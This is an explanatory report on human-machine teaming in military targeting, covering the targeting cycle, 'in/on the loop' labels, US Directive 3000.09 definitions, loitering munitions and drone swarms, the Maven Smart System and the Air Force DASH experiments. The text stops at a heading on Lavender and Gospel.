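# Humans in and on the loop: human-machine teaming in military targeting, loitering munitions and drone swarms

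## How attacks are decided, and what "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

Human-machine teaming in military targeting is the division of work between people and software when an armed force finds, chooses and attacks targets. Software now recognises objects in drone video, proposes targets to headquarters staff, steers munitions in the last part of their flight and coordinates groups of drones. People still make some of the decisions, but which ones they make varies by weapon and sometimes by mission.

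Suppose a drone circling above a road films a truck, and its software marks the truck as a military target. If the drone waits until a person has looked at the picture and approved the attack, that person is "in the loop". If it goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can call it off, that person is "on the loop". If nobody is watching, or nobody can reach the drone any more, and it attacks what its software has chosen, people are "out of the loop".

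The same aircraft can operate under more than one of these arrangements. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop". Yet an operator must reportedly still make the final decision to engage or abort, which puts a person in the loop. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online national-security law journal Just Security, traces this account to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. The arrangement depends on software settings and operating procedure, which a force can change, rather than on the airframe.

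The usual example of a weapon with no operator is the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets by itself. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Such claims are hard to settle from outside. A 2021 UN report described attacks in Libya by the Turkish Kargu-2 drone without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes that.

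### The targeting cycle

Approving an attack is one part of a longer sequence, which US doctrine (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Military writers often call this sequence the kill chain. Staff mostly use it for targets that turn up during an operation. For targets that planners chose earlier, they go through the same steps to confirm, change or cancel the earlier decision. Allies use similar sequences. An Italian reservation in NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) refers to a version with an added "exploit" step.

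Finding starts when a camera, a radar warning receiver or a special forces team detects something. People then have to decide what kind of thing it is. They can match it to a target that planners have already developed, treat it as a new target that needs quick action, or pass it to the slower planning process. If they cannot tell what it is, they keep looking. If it is not a target, they discard it or add it to the no-strike list, which records what the force must not attack.

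Fixing the truck means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Staff point more sensors at it and compare the results. They need a positive identification, a location accurate enough for the weapon, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay vulnerable. A human judges whether the identification is good enough. The time estimate matters nearly as much, because it determines how quickly everyone must act afterwards.

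Somebody then has to keep the truck in view until the force knows what the attack did to it. Decisions in the track step are mostly about which sensor to keep on the truck and what to leave unwatched meanwhile. If the sensors lose the truck, for example in a tunnel where a different truck may come out, staff will probably have to repeat the fix, and possibly the search as well.

The decision to attack comes in the step that doctrine calls "target". Staff check that the attack would serve the commander's objectives, and that the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire) allow it. They estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property, choose a weapon and make sure that friendly forces are clear. Then someone with the authority approves the attack. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this step can take a long time because it has so many requirements.

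In the engage step, the order goes out to the unit, which has to receive and understand it. Identification continues during the attack in case a change affects the decision, such as a bus pulling up beside the truck. The decision left to a person is whether to let the attack continue. Staff then assess whether the weapon hit, how bad the damage is, and whether to attack again. They generally do not recommend another attack on this first assessment alone, though a confirmed miss can justify one.

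By the time an officer approves an attack, other people have already made several judgements, and the approval is only about as reliable as those judgements. An operator who approves an attack on a truck that software has found, identified and tracked is in the loop at the target step but largely absent from the find, fix and track steps. Under the doctrine, when the system that detects a target can also attack it, find and fix may finish almost together, and the remaining steps may follow with much less coordination and a shorter approval. An armed drone with recognition software fits this description.

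### Boyd's cycle and the value of speed

The theory behind the wish to shorten the sequence comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, and grew out of air combat. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of briefing slides from 1987, describes combat as a contest between two cycles of observation, orientation (making sense of what one has observed), decision and action. Soldiers call this cycle the OODA loop. A side that completes it faster changes the situation before its opponent has made sense of the last change. The opponent then acts on an outdated picture and, Boyd expected, falls into confusion.

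The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that drones able to perceive and act with little or no human input would greatly shorten decision time, and that by 2047 technology could cut the cycle to micro- or nanoseconds. A person needs at least seconds to look at a picture, so by this reasoning human approval is a delay. But attacking sooner is no advantage in Boyd's sense if the target is wrong. In his slides, Boyd calls for observations that are clear as well as quick, and the volume's editor, Grant Hammond, stresses that a force which misreads its surroundings will not contend successfully even with a detailed plan and ample resources.

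### The weapons and the software

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before it dives on a target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy radar transmitters, and Just Security notes that it was arguably already autonomous.

A munition needs a radio link if an operator is to stay involved, and an enemy can jam that link by drowning its signal in interference. Jamming can also block the satellite navigation signals a drone uses to find its position. The 2009 Air Force plan warned that these signals are weak enough for an enemy to jam, which would prevent drone operations that rely on them.

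One answer to jamming is terminal guidance, software that steers the munition to its target in the last part of the flight. Earlier versions of the US Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target after the link had failed, though operators largely flew the weapon themselves up to the final dive. A person had already selected that target, whereas the V2U reportedly selects targets without a person. The two may look identical from the ground, since in both cases a drone with no radio link hits a vehicle.

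Some operations fall between "in the loop" and "on the loop". In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could also use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and could adjust their flight after losing the signal.

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their actions, unlike drones that simply fly at the same time under separate pilots. Anduril offers swarming for the Altius, with one operator commanding the group. Human-machine teaming is a broader term for any arrangement that divides a task between people and software so that each depends on the other. A standard example is the "loyal wingman," which in the Air Force's plan means one pilot directing several large uncrewed aircraft that fly together.

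A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or plans for people to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. The company Scale AI, for instance, promotes AI agents that would process incoming reports and suggest courses of action to commanders. Such software may now matter more than autonomous weapons. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report published just before treaty talks in Geneva, found that autonomous weapons were not yet widespread, but that AI was already increasingly used to generate targets. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that US forces had engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran that year.

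That is one every 86 seconds around the clock. Many people share the work, so the figure does not measure how long anyone spent on each approval. But it explains why Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked, in the same report, what supervision would keep an operator from rubber-stamping the machine's recommendations.

### Where the loop labels came from

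The phrase "in the loop" refers to the feedback loop of control engineering, which is older than Boyd's loop. In a feedback loop, a controller gives a command, observes the result and corrects the next command, as a pilot does when flying by hand. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, dates the decisive step to about 1955 to 1970, when engineers extended their models to cover the whole closed loop, including the human operator.

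Computers made possible another role for people, which engineers called supervisory control. The machine has its own sensors and makes its own decisions for short periods and within narrow limits, while a person monitors it and occasionally redirects it or takes over. For example, an operator might tell an underwater arm to unscrew a nut, watch it work, and take control if something slips. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed such arrangements for undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Three decades later, the U.S. Air Force equated supervisory control with "man on the loop". In the same plan, it merged the engineers' loop with Boyd's and said that people would move from "in" to "on" the loop as the OODA cycle sped up. They would monitor the execution of decisions and keep the power to override them.

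Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts weapons under three labels, which it presents as already in use. In-the-loop weapons deliver force only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. The report also counts an on-the-loop weapon as out of the loop if supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had reason to draw the category widely, but the point holds regardless, since an operator who cannot react in time has no more influence than an absent one. US policy uses its own legal terms, which match the loop labels only loosely. For example, Human Rights Watch (2013) observed that the official term "autonomous weapon system" also covers human-supervised weapons.

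The labels also cause confusion when speakers apply them to different tasks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, then in charge of the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, wanted to take people out of the loop and put them on it. He was referring to flying, where one pilot would oversee a fleet of small drones instead of steering a single aircraft. A human would still decide on airstrikes. Baker's operator would be on the loop for flight and in the loop for attack, so a legal adviser learns very little from hearing that a system has "a human on the loop" without knowing which task the label refers to.

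### Defences that fire in seconds

Weapons that humans only supervise date back to at least 1980, when the US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun against incoming missiles, on a ship. The Navy says the Phalanx does its own searching, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, which is nearly the whole targeting cycle. A land version, C-RAM, went to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. According to a US Army publication, an operator certifies each target. But Peter Singer, a specialist on robotic warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, says operators have half a second to override the machine and doubts that many would try.

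Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, sends its operator a recommendation, and the operator must decide almost at once whether to fire. Germany's Mantis can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. Its operator only monitors the system, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator could override it. Iron Dome nominally has a person in the loop and Mantis at most a person on the loop, but both operators have very little time to think.

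Human Rights Watch accepted that such defences seem less dangerous to civilians, apart from falling shrapnel, because they stay in one place and shoot at munitions. Identifying a rocket heading for a base as a target takes little interpretation, but judging a truck on a road takes much more, and judging a person near a border perhaps more still. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun, tested along the Demilitarized Zone in 2010, detects people by heat and motion. It could not fire without a human command, although an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

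### What to ask of any arrangement

Judging one of these systems requires knowing, beyond its label, whether a person selects the target or accepts a selection made by software. It also requires knowing what information that person uses to decide, and whether any of it comes from a source other than the software that proposed the target. Two further questions are how long after the proposal a refusal can still take effect, and who can stop the attack once it has begun if the enemy is jamming the link.

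## How to classify a weapon by what its operator decides

In the United States, a weapon's official category depends on who selects the target. The Department of Defense defines the categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 wording.

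A reviewer can work through the definitions in this order:

1. Does a person select the target? If the weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone's approval, it is autonomous.
2. Is the target one object or a group? A group counts as selected only if it is a particular set of objects, such as one formation of tanks. "Any tank" is not a selection.
3. Can the weapon substitute another target for the selected one? If the force means it to do so, the weapon is autonomous. If a substitution could happen only by mistake, the weapon is still semi-autonomous.
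4. Can a person stop the weapon in time? If so, an autonomous weapon counts as operator-supervised.
5. Which modes does the weapon have, and which of them has the force authorised? The earlier answers may differ from mode to mode.

Suppose an operator marks a truck on a screen, and a munition follows that truck through jamming until it hits. The munition is semi-autonomous, even though nobody could have called it off. Now suppose the truck disappears under a bridge and the munition's software, as designed, starts searching for another military truck. The munition is then operating as an autonomous weapon, and because the link is down, nobody is supervising it.

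The person who selects the target may not be the one holding the controls. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the crew for a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone at three to six people. A pilot flies it, someone else watches the sensor feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. A reviewer who interviews only the pilot would miss the decision that the classification depends on.

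### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once someone has activated it. Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. The 2012 edition used "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, still quotes it that way. Dropping "human" changes little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

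An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. That phrase sets a time limit but doesn't specify its length. If one wrong shot is unacceptable, a stop button that works only after that shot doesn't meet the definition. C-RAM's half-second would be hard to defend legally if the gun fired at anything other than incoming munitions.

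A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. A force could automate most of the targeting cycle and still have a semi-autonomous weapon, so long as a person chose the target. The Congressional Research Service notes that the categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

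The semi-autonomous category also includes munitions that nobody can recall. A lock-on-after-launch missile switches on its seeker, the sensor that homes in on a target, only in flight, and then pursues what the seeker finds. It may be unable to tell the selected ship from another of similar size. It counts as semi-autonomous because of the crew's procedure: they must fire so that, as far as possible, only the selected target lies in the area the seeker will search. If a crew fired the same missile into a crowded strait without that precaution, there would be no basis for classifying it as semi-autonomous.

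The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. The Department of Defense gives laser- and wire-guided weapons as examples of hand-guided munitions. A small attack drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact would presumably also count as hand-guided. Adding terminal guidance would bring the drone under the directive as a semi-autonomous weapon, subject to testing and interface requirements. For example, its display would have to make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

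Bondar and Mande think the definition has a larger gap. They argue that people still apply it to the flying weapon itself, while the choice of target is moving into command software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many munitions at once. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether in a munition or running as software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive's test is about function, so extending it to software fits its logic. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include a weapon's related equipment, so a munition and the software that commands it may already count as one weapon system.

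But the same paper also claims that the new definition would cover every agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. The definition is much narrower. A program that proposes targets for a person to approve can lead to a kill, but it does not select and engage targets without further intervention. Such programs need their own controls, and calling them autonomous weapons would blur the directive's distinction.

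### Where the loop labels fail to match

The Congressional Research Service matches semi-autonomous weapons to "human in the loop", supervised ones to "on the loop" and autonomous ones to "out of the loop". The Pentagon avoids these phrases. Before the 2023 directive, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that "human in the loop" had never appeared in US defence policy, and the directive does not use the phrase either.

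The loop labels match the directive's categories well enough for conversation, but they differ in several ways. The directive counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, whereas the loop labels (and the congressional primer) treat the two as separate categories. A Phalanx gun with an attentive operator is therefore an "autonomous weapon system" in US policy and "on the loop" in ordinary usage. An official who says that a force has no autonomous weapons might mean that it has no unsupervised ones, or that it has no supervised ones either.

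An operator "in" the loop has more control over the choice of target than one "on" it, as the labels also suggest, but can have less control after firing. An operator who fires a lock-on-after-launch missile has selected the target but can do nothing more once the missile has left, whereas one who supervises a defensive gun may be able to stop it between bursts, despite having selected nothing. The second arrangement could be safer if the worry is that a bus will pull up beside the target at the last moment.

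Jamming causes another mismatch. A weapon that attacks by itself under supervision goes from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" whenever its link fails, perhaps several times in one flight. Its category under the directive stays the same because it depends on how the weapon was designed. A legal adviser who reads "operator-supervised" in a file still has to find out how often the supervisor will have a working link.

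### The tank formation that scatters

A person who selects a group makes one decision that may authorise a dozen attacks, so the group's limits matter. The directive describes a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. It expressly excludes a general class of targets and a type of target, such as one model of tank.

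Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in July 2026, tested this wording on a hard case. A brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The formation fits the definition at launch, but the tanks have split up to look for cover by the time the swarm arrives. Tan writes that it is uncertain whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. He thinks a search would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original selection. If the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the target was responsible.

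The tanks arguably still count, because the commander selected the tanks and their spacing was incidental. One of the directive's own examples is a flight of aircraft, and pilots under attack are likely to break formation. If scattering cancelled the selection, the definition would fail in an ordinary situation that its drafters had in mind. The Pentagon also does not require certainty, since its provision on lock-on-after-launch missiles allows procedures that make it as likely as possible that the weapon finds only what the operator selected.

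However, the swarm's software can recognise a tank, or perhaps a certain model of tank, but it cannot tell from a camera image whether that tank was part of the formation 20 minutes ago. At 30 kilometres an hour a tank covers 10 kilometres in that time, so the formation could be spread over some 300 square kilometres. Searching such an area for tanks means searching for a type of target, which the directive excludes. Drawing a boundary around the area narrows the class of targets but does not make it a particular set of vehicles.

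The better answer probably depends on tracking. If a surveillance drone has followed each tank since the selection, the tanks are the same objects that the commander chose, however far apart they are. If nobody has followed them, the case for continuing depends on what else might be in the area. If there is no other armour for miles, any tank the swarm finds is very likely one of the originals, and the reasoning for lock-on-after-launch missiles might also apply. On a contested front, some of the tanks may well belong to another unit. Attacking those might be lawful, since they are enemy tanks, but no person selected them, so the swarm would have acted as an autonomous weapon.

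Another part of the directive addresses this problem by requiring weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A swarm that arrives to find no formation should therefore request operator input, or end the attack if jamming blocks the request. A commander can settle some of this in advance by setting how long the approval lasts, how far the search may extend and how many vehicles it covers. For example, approval to attack a formation of ten tanks does not cover an eleventh. Tan wants the Pentagon to state how tightly bounded a group must be. Until it does, two careful lawyers could classify the same swarm differently.

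### What the Altius can do and what its users allow

Anduril's Altius drone shows how far a weapon's abilities can differ from its permitted use. When the company introduced the armed versions, it described the aircraft as autonomous and said that it had already demonstrated coordinated strikes and target recognition, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. ASDNews' *ALTIUS-700M Hits All Targets in Successful Test* (2024) reports that the larger model can fly for 75 minutes and that each drone in a group under one operator can have its own mission. These claims all come from the manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in the drone. If they are accurate, the Altius could work as an operator-supervised autonomous system.

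The operator reportedly approves every strike, though, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous in use. Tan concludes that a weapon is autonomous when it can select and attack targets by itself and its users have chosen to let it. That reading is sensible, but the directive's definitions overlap. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone that can attack alone, but whose users mean to approve each strike, fits both definitions.

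The rules on senior approval mostly resolve the overlap. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from that review only if the force does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode, and commanders must then use it in line with the approval it received. A supervised mode in both the software and the manual therefore counts as an autonomous mode, even if no unit has ever switched it on. A mode that exists only as an unused possibility in the code is harder to classify.

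Bondar and Mande's proposed definition would avoid this problem because it depends only on what the agent can do. The Altius would then be autonomous whatever its settings, so a software update or a hurried order could not change its class unnoticed. But a drone whose operator approves every strike would share a category with one that has no operator.

The distinction already matters in practice for the US Army. Roaten's May 2026 report for the defence publisher Janes, *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*, described plans to launch the armed Altius-700M from a helicopter that July and gave its range as about 290 kilometres. A soldier had already operated one during that year's African Lion exercise. The link to the operator may be hard to maintain at such distances. A reviewer should ask what the drone does if the link drops while it is waiting for approval,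 because a drone that then attacks without approval has an autonomous mode, even if its manufacturer doesn't call it one.

### Levels of automation, one function at a time

Engineers worked on finer descriptions long before the Pentagon wrote its definitions. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of undersea vehicles included a ten-level scale of automation. In the version most people now use, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person entirely.

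On this scale, "in the loop" covers levels up to 5. "On the loop" covers levels 6 and 7, which are very different for people in the target area. At level 6, a supervisor who spots a mistake can prevent the attack. At level 7, the supervisor learns of the attack when the munition is already on its way, and may still be able to abort it or stop the next one.

A single number for a whole weapon is still too coarse, because different parts of the job can be automated to different degrees. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function gets its own level. For the Altius, the division looks roughly like this:

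| Function | Supervised use, as Anduril marketed it | Approved use, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | High: the drone's sensors search the area that the operator assigned | The same |
| Analysing information | High: software recognises and tracks possible targets | The same |
| Selecting a decision | Level 6 or 7: software decides to attack, and the operator can intervene | Level 5: software proposes, and the operator decides whether to attack |
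| Carrying out the action | High: the drone flies the attack | The same, once the operator has approved |

The levels are inferences from public descriptions, and a reviewer with the technical file could fill in the cells more exactly, but the two columns differ substantially in only one row. Requiring approval returns the decision to attack to a person but does not change the software that finds and identifies the target. If that software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the operator in the right-hand column sees a mislabeled picture and has to notice the error.

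An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, proposes a grid for a similar purpose. Its three dimensions are the phase of targeting, the tempo of the operation and the role of the AI, which may support a decision, recommend one, or recommend and then execute it. Five phases, three tempos and three roles give 45 cells, and the article leaves the Australian armed forces to write a standard for each. That would be a lot of doctrine to write, but tempo is a useful addition to the engineers' scheme, because an operator working at level 5 has a very different job with 90 seconds to think than with an hour.

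### Definitions outside the United States

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and published definitions differ widely in which weapons they cover. The broadest in common use comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2021 position, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The person who activated it does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen. A weapon that works this way counts as autonomous even if someone is supervising it and can switch it off.

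China's definition is close to the opposite extreme. Its 2018 position paper for the UN talks listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, its effects are indiscriminate, and it can learn from its surroundings and expand its functions beyond what people expected. Few military planners would want such a weapon, and a ban written in these terms would exempt nearly every system now in service. China later proposed distinguishing between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which also keeps the forbidden category small.

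The United Kingdom's 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft also set a strict standard for autonomy, but used a different test. It reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent and direction and choose a course of action based on that understanding. It called a machine that follows predefined rules to a predictable result "automated". More recent British policy focuses on what people must do. The Cove quotes a 2024 Ministry of Defence publication that requires "appropriate human oversight", and an earlier paper that refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of an autonomous weapon, since it had none.

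NATO's glossary applies "autonomous" to any system that decides and acts to reach its goals within set parameters, based on what it has learned about a changing situation. Such a system's course of action may be unpredictable. The alliance's principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The US directive similarly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. Phrases like these set a standard for the people involved, and a reviewer cannot use them to sort weapons into classes.

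Official definitions classify the Phalanx gun in its automatic mode differently. Under the US directive, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if the crew can stop it in time. The Red Cross's definition counts it as autonomous with or without a crew. It falls outside China's 2018 description because sailors can switch it off and it does not teach itself new functions. British doctrine of 2017 classifies it as only automated, which allowed the United Kingdom to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons while the Royal Navy carried the Phalanx on its ships. NATO's glossary could support either classification, depending on how much weight the reader gives to unpredictability.

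Allies who fight together therefore cannot rely on each other's labels. An article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by a partner's software, and who has to ask a legal officer whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies. According to the article, Australians in that position in practice work to the standard the partner has built into the tool.

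## Before launch: software that proposes targets

The Australian commander with 90 seconds to decide is looking at the output of a decision-support system. A person still selects the target, but the software has already done much of the choosing by filtering the options.

The main example is the Maven Smart System, the US armed forces' principal targeting software. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military work, at first by searching drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and may now have about 80,000, an estimate that relies on Palantir's own claim about growth. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus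 on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command uses the system and that the Pentagon has decided to give it stable long-term funding.

### From sensor data to a proposed attack

Suppose the truck from the earlier example is somewhere in Maven's data. The system first merges its sources, which can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Analysts used to consult such sources on separate terminals and sometimes compared printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that people spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

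The analyst now sees the truck on a single map. The sources behind the map are still available, but the analyst has to think to open them. The analyst may not realize that one report is three hours old, or that two reports that seem to confirm each other came from the same intercepted call. Someone comparing printouts might have noticed these problems, but would have checked far fewer trucks.

Computer-vision models then search the video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything they recognise as a possible target. Analysts are supposed to check these labels. Without the software, often nobody would look at the images. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company,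 told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

An analyst who checks the model's boxes can catch false alarms, such as a bus labeled "troop carrier", but is much less likely to catch omissions, because an object the model missed has no box to check. The model can miss civilians as well as enemy trucks. If it detects only vehicles, a family standing beside a truck may be visible in the picture, but no box draws the analyst's attention to them.

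The next step is to rank the targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask Maven for lists of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and have it rank them by strategic importance. Commanders will probably spend most of their time on the top of the list. Targets below the cutoff are effectively discarded, and the reasons for the order are usually lost too. Peter Layton argues in a 2025 analysis, summarised by The Cove, that such software is biased towards what it can quantify and towards easier targets. It could therefore rank an easily found truck above a more important command post.

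For the truck, Maven then proposes aircraft or other units that could attack it. The Pentagon's public demonstrations show a user comparing the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Maven can also display information about civilians in the area, but a reviewer should ask whether expected civilian harm affects the ranking. If it does not, the list may put a nearby jet with a heavy bomb above a slower drone with a small warhead, and somebody then has to argue against the top-ranked option.

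The person with authority receives a short proposal, perhaps with a confidence score. In The Cove's fictional example the score is 0.94. If that were a well-calibrated probability, about 60 of every 1,000 proposals with the same score would be wrong. The commander also needs to know what the score refers to, because high confidence that an object is a truck is no evidence about whether it carries rockets or flour. The Cove suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and any warning about where the data came from, and that the commander acknowledge each one before approving.

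The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Klare adds that the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so an error in one assessment can carry over into the next list.

### Who approves, and how many people it takes

Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) describes an Army procedure in which analysts verify the target, lawyers review the attack and a commander decides. Formally, then, Maven has a person in the loop at the decision to attack.

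The number of people behind that decision has changed. CSIS quotes an assessment of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. According to that assessment, the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for satellite imagery, also claimed that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. CSIS gives no measurements to support either figure.

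CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but its evidence is about speed and headcount. Many of the 2,000 people in the older cell presumably moved data between systems, and losing that work does no harm. Others knew something about the target or the area and could object. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* makes this point about planning staffs, saying that their mix of expertise works as a set of checks, whereas nobody can easily reconstruct how an AI system weighed the same factors. Judging whether the smaller cell is as reliable as the larger one would require comparing their mistakes.

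### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The experiments concern battle management, which means deciding which forces should do what during an operation. In the first round, a two-week event in April 2025, operators and programmers built prototype tools together, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*.

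The second round, that summer, compared software with all-human teams. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force, reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to that of the human teams, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is around 300 solutions per problem, far more than a commander can read, so they have to be narrowed down first. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though the Air Force predicted that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

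In the third round, in September 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team brought tools to Las Vegas, where American, Canadian and British operators tried them. The task was to draw up courses of action. For a bomber, that might mean choosing a route and arranging the refuelling, surveillance and suppression of air defences that the route requires. The results looked very good for the machines:

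| | People, typical result | Software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

These figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, and compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover such a scenario, which may also have lowered the human score. Henley does not give the number of plans or explain who judged them. Surprisingly for an experiment on teaming, the account has no score for people working with the tools. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the operators something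 to build on. It would be useful to know how good the plans were once the operators had finished with them, and how long that took.

A staff exercise is a reasonable way to measure some things. Every team can get the same problem, and the organisers know the whole scenario, which nobody does in combat, so they can count the plans in which an aircraft runs out of fuel or arrives too late. The speed gain in DASH is also large enough that a fairer comparison would probably still show one.

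Combat adds difficulties that the organisers may not have thought of, such as decoys or an old record that everyone believes is current. The DASH simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The organisers reported no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from the AI), which is encouraging but covers only one scenario. The published scores are for plans, and a plan that is valid in every respect can still send the bomber to a building that the staff have wrongly identified.

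Better evidence would have to come from real headquarters. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from CSET at Georgetown University, recommends placing data and evaluation teams at the regional commands and having operators and software engineers develop the tools together, as the 18th Airborne Corps does.

### Lavender and Gospel

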